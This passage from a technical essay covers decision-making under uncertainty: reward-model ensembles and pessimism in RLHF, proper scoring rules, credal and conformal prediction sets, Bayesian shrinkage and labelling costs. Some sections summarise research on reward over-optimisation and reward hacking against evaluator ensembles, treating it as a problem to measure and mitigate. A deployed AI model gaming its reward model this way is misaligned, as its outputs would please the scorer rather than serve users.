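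Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect these rules to the multiplier criterion. With rewards instead of costs, the opponent tries to lower the score, and the result is

−θ × ln(average of exp(−reward/θ))

A very large θ gives the mean, and a θ close to zero gives the lowest score. The formula mean − variance/(2θ) is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

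The approximation can be far off if they don't. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. With θ at 1, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the approximation gives 0.28. With θ at 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the approximation gives −2.6, well below the lowest of the ten scores. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at 71% of the true variance for an ensemble of five.

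### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but several kinds persisted because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

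Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out why. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has a variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

The variance of the judges' average error never falls below ρσ², however many judges there are, where σ² is the variance of each judge's error and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. In one test, four judges reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

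Disagreement between judges measures only the part of the error that they don't share. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by one point. Their scores would look the same if long answers really were one point better, so the developer can't distinguish the two situations from the scores alone. The developer needs outside evidence, such as answers that people or a program have checked.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 maths problems, with 32 answers to each from a weak language model. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Of these, the lowest-score rule and an uncertainty penalty each picked a correct answer for 13, and the plain mean for 12. The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit from pessimism, but every rule failed to pick a correct answer for most of the 44 problems.

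In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its prediction error is large for unfamiliar answers, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. The table shows the share of correct final answers when choosing among 512 answers. The researchers train the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

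| Selection rule | GSM8K | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward alone had reached 79.3% with fewer answers to choose from, so the penalty mostly prevented a decline. On the two harder sets, the best rule was to pick the most familiar answer regardless of reward. The penalty may therefore work partly as a second measure of quality. In one of the researchers' examples, it lowered the ranking of a long, wrong answer that also lacked the required format.

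In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) build the pessimism into the reward model itself. They repeatedly select the answer it scores highest out of 64, then adjust it to score those selected answers lower relative to ordinary ones while still predicting the recorded preferences. They then used this reward model to train a model that writes summaries. The table shows how often another language model rated its summaries above human-written ones when it was trained with and without the usual relative-entropy penalty.

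| Reward model | With the usual penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented a collapse when nothing else restrained the language model, but the usual penalty on the ordinary reward did almost as well. Using both was worse than using either alone.

### Bayesian shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. A developer starts with a prior distribution for the options' true values and moves each estimate towards the prior mean. If everything is normally distributed,

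shrunk estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. The shrunk estimate is the expected true value given the data. Selecting an option afterwards uses no further information, so the winner's shrunk estimate is right on average if the prior is right. The developer can then simply choose the highest expected value, with no aversion to ambiguity.

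Like subtracting a constant, shrinkage leaves the ranking alone if all the estimates are equally precise and share a prior. With unequal precision, it can disagree with a pessimistic rule. In this example, the prior mean is 0 and the standard errors are 0.1 and 1:

| | Well-measured option | Poorly measured option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 0.50 | 2.00 | Poorly measured |
| Minus two standard errors | 0.30 | 0.00 | Well measured |
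| Shrunk, prior standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Poorly measured |
| Shrunk, prior standard deviation 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.40 | Well measured |

If true values typically vary by 1, the pessimist gives up an expected gain of 0.5. If they vary by only 0.5, the high estimate is probably due to luck, and both methods reject it.

The developer can often estimate the prior from the options, as in the hierarchical Bayesian analysis that the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1. If 100 estimates also have a variance of about 1, the true values hardly differ and w should be near zero. If the estimates have a variance of 2, half of that variance comes from real differences and w should be about one half.

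If the prior is wrong, the winner's shrunk estimate can still be too high or too low. But Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that one version of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

### Ordinary supervised training

Supervised training also selects the option that looks best, since it searches for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Part of the generalisation gap is therefore the optimiser's curse. A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's expected loss, but it doesn't help training choose a better model.

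The argument for penalising uncertain options is weaker here than in offline reinforcement learning. A labelled case shows the loss from every possible decision, so the same 1,000 labels test every model. Sampling error affects similar models in much the same way and largely cancels when the developer compares them. Loss estimates can still differ in precision if some models make rare, large errors, and Duchi and Namkoong's variance penalty accounts for this. Lam's theorem limits what the penalty can achieve when data are plentiful.

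The comparison with offline reinforcement learning is closer if past decisions determined which labels exist. A bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it grants the loan, so it has little data on the kinds of applicant it used to refuse. A few loans that happened to be repaid could make one of those kinds look safe.

The curse can also arise when a model makes separate decisions for many kinds of case. Suppose the screening operator has 100 kinds, each with 1,000 labels and a true danger rate of 0.3%. An operator who treats each kind separately approves the roughly 20 kinds with at most one dangerous label. The estimated cost of approving these kinds averages 0.38 per case, but the true cost is 1.5. The estimate is too low because the operator selected kinds whose samples happened to contain too few dangerous cases.

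The operator could use a 95% bound for each kind or pool the labels from all 100, which is shrinkage with w = 0. The table gives the average cost per case.

| True rate in every kind | Separate estimates | Separate 95% bounds | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3% | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bounds again lead the operator to refer everything, while pooling gives the right decision at both rates, because 100,000 labels are enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%. This example favours pooling because all the kinds have the same rate. If a few were much more dangerous than the rest, full pooling would hide them, so the operator would have to estimate how much the kinds differ and shrink each kind's estimated rate only part of the way towards the pooled rate.

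## Pessimism in the training loss or in the decision rule

When an operator has good reason to doubt an error rate, the developer can either train the model on a pessimistic objective or train it in the ordinary way and apply a cautious rule to its outputs. The choice matters because a pessimistic objective can change what the outputs mean.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts. It is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises the expected loss by reporting them, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logistic loss, also called log-loss, is strictly proper. It equals −ln r, where r is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a case is safe with probability 0.8. A forecast that gives "safe" a probability of r has an expected loss of

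−0.8 × ln r − 0.2 × ln(1 − r)

The slope of this expression is −0.8/r + 0.2/(1 − r), which is zero only when r is 0.8. The same holds for any other true probability, so a flexible enough model trained on enough data learns to report the true probabilities.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, prove that minimising CVaR breaks this property. CVaR counts only the amount by which each loss exceeds a threshold. In their example the threshold is 0.5, so the model minimises

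0.8 × max(−ln r − 0.5, 0) + 0.2 × max(−ln(1 − r) − 0.5, 0)

Raising r reduces the first term until r reaches about 0.61, where the loss on a safe case is 0.5. After that the first term stays at zero, so raising r further only increases the second. The model therefore outputs 0.61 and 0.39 instead of 0.8 and 0.2.

It gives the same forecast for every true probability above 0.61. A case that is 65% likely to be safe gets the same forecast as one that is 99.9% likely to be safe, so nobody can recover the true probability from the forecast.

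Some pessimistic objectives distort probabilities in a way that users can undo. With log-loss and a relative-entropy penalty, the best report raises the true odds to the power θ/(1 + θ). When θ is 1, true odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, or probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. A user who knows that θ is 1 can square the reported odds to recover the true ones.

### Changing costs and shared models

Suppose the screening operator uses forecasts from the CVaR example. One case has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous and another has a 30% chance, but the model reports 39% for both. With the usual cost table, the operator refers both, although approving the first would have a lower expected cost. If the cost of a missed danger later falls from 500 to 5, the break-even rate rises to 20%. The operator should still approve the first case and refer the second, but both have the same forecast, so the developer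 has to retrain the model. With accurate forecasts, the operator would only have to change the break-even rate. The same problem arises if two hospitals with different costs share one model.

Several users can rely on the same forecasts even if the forecasts aren't exactly right. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, study a weaker condition called decision calibration. For the screening operator, it requires the average forecast to match the actual rate of danger among the cases the operator would approve, and also among those the operator would refer. They prove that if this condition holds, no cautious rule based on the forecasts has a better worst case than trusting them.

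This is because trusting the forecasts has the same expected cost in every world that meets the condition, including the one where every forecast is exactly right and no other rule does better. If a second hospital has a break-even rate of 1%, the developer can also check the forecasts on both sides of 1%, and both hospitals can then trust the same model.

Kiyani and colleagues also tested a cautious rule for forecasts that meet only a weaker condition, which forecasts trained on squared error tend to meet. On bicycle-rental data, the cautious rule had an average utility of 0.463, compared with 0.474 for trusting the forecasts. Under the distribution that was worst for trusting the forecasts, the cautious rule's average was 0.412, compared with 0.393 for trusting them.

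These results assume that the conditions still hold when the model is in use. If an old filter removed two thirds of the dangerous cases from the data, the forecasts could pass every check on those data and still be about a third of the true rate.

### A cautious rule for unfamiliar cases

Löhr and colleagues keep a proper scoring rule in training and add the caution afterwards. Their method has five steps:

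1. Train a network with ordinary log-loss.
2. For each new case, find the 200 most similar training examples, judged by the network's internal features. Give each one a weight between 0 and 1, with closer examples getting more.
3. Add up the weights in each class. The total is the evidence, e, and each class's share of it is the local estimate of that class's probability.
4. Form a set of every distribution p for which the relative entropy of the local estimate from p is at most ln(1/α)/e. In practice, they use the range of probabilities that this allows for each class.
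5. Choose the output whose expected excess loss over a threshold is lowest under the worst distribution in the set. Held-out data determine the threshold.

The set widens where similar training examples are scarce, because halving the evidence doubles the permitted relative entropy. The relative entropy also runs in the opposite direction from the one in earlier ambiguity sets, so the set can include dangers that are missing from the data. If all the similar examples are safe, the highest plausible rate of danger is

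1 − α^(1/e)

With α at 0.95, that rate is 0.51% when the evidence is 10 and 0.05% when it is 100. A screening operator who plans for the worst rate would refer a case with evidence of 10 and approve one with evidence of 100.

The method can't detect every gap in the data. If a filter removed dangerous cases that looked like ordinary ones, a new case of that kind will still have many similar examples in the data, nearly all of them safe, so the set will be narrow and too optimistic.

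### Separate settings for doubt and for bad outcomes

The method has two parameters. The plausibility level α controls how much the rule guards against uncertainty about the probabilities, and the tail share τ controls how much it focuses on the worst losses.

| α | τ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Lowest expected loss under the best estimate |
| Below 1 | 1 | Maxmin: lowest worst-case expected loss over the set |
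| 1 | Below 1 | Lowest CVaR under the best estimate |
| Below 1 | Near 0 | Lowest loss in the worst outcome that the set allows |
| Near 0 | Any | Lowest loss in the worst of all outcomes |

Löhr and colleagues argue that safety requires both kinds of caution, because a rule that is averse only to ambiguity will accept a known, severe risk that is favourable on average. But if the cost table already reflects how bad each outcome is, accepting that risk is correct. An operator with such a table should set τ to 1 and use only α. A lower τ could make the screening rule very crude. With any threshold from 1 up to 500, referral has no excess loss and a missed danger does, so the operator refers whenever danger has any plausible probability.

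### Tests on medical images, triage and driving

Löhr and colleagues trained networks on microscope images of tissue and tested them on images with five levels of artificial corruption. At every level, the CVaR of their method's log-loss was no higher than that of two methods that train on CVaR directly, and the advantage grew with the corruption. Their method's average loss was slightly higher on lightly corrupted images and lower on heavily corrupted ones. In a separate test on blood-cell images, the method's sets widened as accuracy fell, while those of competing methods barely changed.

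The results for average loss are more persuasive than those for CVaR. Log-loss has no upper limit, so its CVaR favors vague forecasts, and a model that gives every class the same probability scores well on it. With a bounded loss based on squared error, the advantage grew less with the corruption.

In a simulated triage test, a hospital can send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carries a penalty of 20, and admitting a healthy one carries a penalty of 8. Some septic patients have unusual symptoms, and the training data contain only about six of them, where a representative sample would contain 120. Ordinary training led to an average penalty of 1.63 per patient and a tail penalty (CVaR) of 10.2. The cautious rule reduced the tail penalty to 6.7 but raised the average to 1.97.

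If the costs are right, the hospital should minimise the average cost, and the cautious rule raised it by 21%, even though the training data under-represented the most dangerous patients. Applying the same rule to the network's own forecasts sent nearly everyone to intensive care and roughly tripled the average cost.

The test also showed a weakness of putting caution in the training loss. When the researchers removed all the unusual septic patients from the training data, a method that trained on CVaR failed just as ordinary training did, because it had no losses from those patients to weight more heavily. The tail cost of the cautious rule hardly changed, since its sets were wide for unusual patients whether or not the training data included any with sepsis.

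In the driving task, a simulated car can take a short road through three hazardous cells or a long, safe detour. Each hazardous cell causes a crash 10% of the time, so the short road ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. Three agents planned their routes from a fixed record of past observations:

- An agent that maximised expected reward under its best estimates nearly always took the short road.
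- An agent averse only to bad outcomes took the short road while no crash had been recorded, because it estimated the chance of a crash as zero. It switched to the detour once the data contained enough crashes.
- An agent averse to both ambiguity and bad outcomes always took the detour. After eight crash-free observations of a cell, it still treated a 21% chance of a crash there as plausible.

The comparison shows that aversion to bad outcomes doesn't protect an agent from dangers missing from its estimate. It doesn't show that the third agent made the best choices. Under the stated rewards, an agent that knows the crash rate should take the short road, which has an expected reward of 20.4, compared with 14 for the detour. If that seems reckless, the crash penalty of 8 is too low, and raising it to 32 would make the detour better on average.

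An agent averse only to ambiguity (τ = 1) would take the detour after eight crash-free observations per cell but the short road after 20, when the highest plausible crash rate is 9%. If the rewards are right, caution about an unknown rate should decrease with more data in this way, but Löhr and colleagues did not test such an agent. They say their method depends on the quality of the network's features, and they leave open whether its sets can have formal guarantees.

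### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee of that kind. It uses held-out data to build a set of possible outcomes for each case, such as "pneumonia or COVID-19". These sets contain the true outcome at least, say, 98% of the time. The guarantee holds for any model if the held-out and future cases come from the same source.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that such sets suit users who care about value-at-risk, here the utility they can count on with 98% probability. These users should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. In a test on chest X-rays, choosing the action with the highest expected utility left over 60% of COVID-19 patients without treatment or further tests. The worst-case rule cut that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by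 less than 5%.

Value-at-risk is a poor goal when the rarest outcomes are the most expensive. A 99% set for a screening case with a 0.1% chance of danger can leave danger out. The operator then approves, whether a missed danger costs 500 or 5 million. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this by scoring each action as

worst loss inside the set + miss rate × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside it)

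and leaving out the second term if it is negative. With a 99% set that contains only "safe", approval scores 0.01 × 500 = 5, so the operator refers. With a 99.9% set, approval scores 0.5 and the operator approves. This is maxmin over every rate of danger from zero to the miss rate. When Wang and Dobriban made severe mistakes ten times as costly in the X-ray test, the losses of the uncorrected rule rose sharply at higher miss rates. Their rule's average loss stayed close to that of maximising expected utility, and it almost eliminated the worst mistakes.

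Average coverage can also hide a dangerously high miss rate for one action. If a model approves a tenth of cases and its sets miss the truth 2% of the time overall, all the misses could be among the approvals, giving them a miss rate of 20%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the coverage to hold separately for each action. In tests on two real data sets, its method greatly reduced the miss rates for individual actions while keeping utility similar.

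### When caution has to enter during training

The argument for proper scoring rules assumes that a model can report the right probability for every case. A small model can't, so the loss determines which distinctions it learns. Suppose a model can learn only one more distinction between two equally common kinds of case. It could separate cases with a 40% chance of danger from those with a 60% chance, or cases with a 0.1% chance from those with a 0.3% chance. The first distinction reduces log-loss more than 70 times as much as the second, but it is useless to the screening operator, who refers both kinds anyway. The second would save 0.25 per case, because the operator could approve the safer kind.

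That is a reason to train on the real costs, even without pessimism. Doubt about the rates can add a reason for pessimism. Suppose there are two kinds of danger, A and B, and the model can learn to recognise only one. The rate of A is firmly established at 0.1%. The rate of B is estimated at 0.06% but could be 0.18%. The table gives the cost per case of the dangers the model would miss.

| Model learns to recognise | Cost at the estimated rates | Cost if B is at 0.18% |
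|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model learns to recognise A under ordinary training and B under worst-case training. If it has learned A, a cautious decision rule can't make up for its failure to recognise B. The model classifies cases of B as safe, so the operator can only approve them along with the safe cases, for a worst-case loss of 0.90, or refer everything, for a loss of 1.

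This choice is less likely to arise with large networks that can fit all their training data, but they can still learn the wrong features. If a network identifies waterbirds by the water behind them, its output may contain little information that a later decision rule could use to recognize a waterbird on land. Group DRO, or sampling the rare groups more often, can change what the network learns.

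Grau-Moya and colleagues train caution into an agent by changing its experience instead of its loss. During training, the agent receives the predictions of an ensemble, whose members tend to disagree in new situations, and learns how to act when they do, so its caution can vary with the situation. Changing the degree of caution later would probably require retraining the agent, because the caution is part of its learned behaviour.

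### Labelling more cases

The operator can also reduce the doubt by having more cases labelled. Suppose the operator still gives a weight of 8/9 to a danger rate of 0.05% and 1/9 to a rate of 0.5%, and has 100,000 future cases to screen. An expert can label 1,000 extra cases at a cost of 1 each. Given these weights, the operator should refer future cases if at least three of the new labels are "dangerous", and otherwise approve them. The table gives the expected total cost, including the labels.

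| True rate | Approve all | Refer all | Label 1,000 cases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25,000 | 100,000 | 27,000 |
| 0.5% | 250,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Weighted average | 50,000 | 100,000 | 37,000 |

Labelling costs far less on average than the cautious choice of referring everything, and it avoids most of the loss from approving everything if the higher rate is the true one. On the weighted average, the labels save more than they cost only if there are more than about 1,600 future cases when the alternative is referring everything, or more than about 7,300 when the alternative is approving everything. An operator who uses maxmin would still refuse the labels, because they raise the cost at the worst rate.

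The labels also have to represent the cases the operator will face. Suppose the operator has 100,000 labels that show a rate of 0.1%, but thinks there is an even chance that a filter removed two thirds of the dangerous cases. A thousand labels from the new site would save about 0.13 per future case, so they are worth collecting if the operator expects more than about 7,400 cases.

Labelling the cases with the most uncertain rates can waste money. If the rate for one kind of case could be anything from 1% to 20%, the operator refers those cases anyway, and labelling them is unlikely to change that. A range from 0.05% to 0.5% is much narrower, but it includes the break-even rate of 0.2%, so labelling could change the decision. The best cases to label are common ones whose plausible rates lie on both sides of break-even. The sets that Löhr and colleagues construct could help find them.

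Their triage test gives some evidence of how much labels can help. With 30 unusual septic patients in the training data instead of six, the tail cost of ordinary training fell from 10.2 to 7.4. That is about 80% of the reduction that the cautious rule achieved with only six. At the simulated frequencies, a hospital would have to label about 800 random patients to find 24 more, but only about 90 if it labelled just the patients with unusual symptoms.

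Referral can supply labels too, because an expert examines every referred case. The screening operator could refer the first 1,000 new cases, count the dangerous ones and then decide whether to approve the rest. Approving new cases from the start would produce no labels unless someone checked the outcomes.
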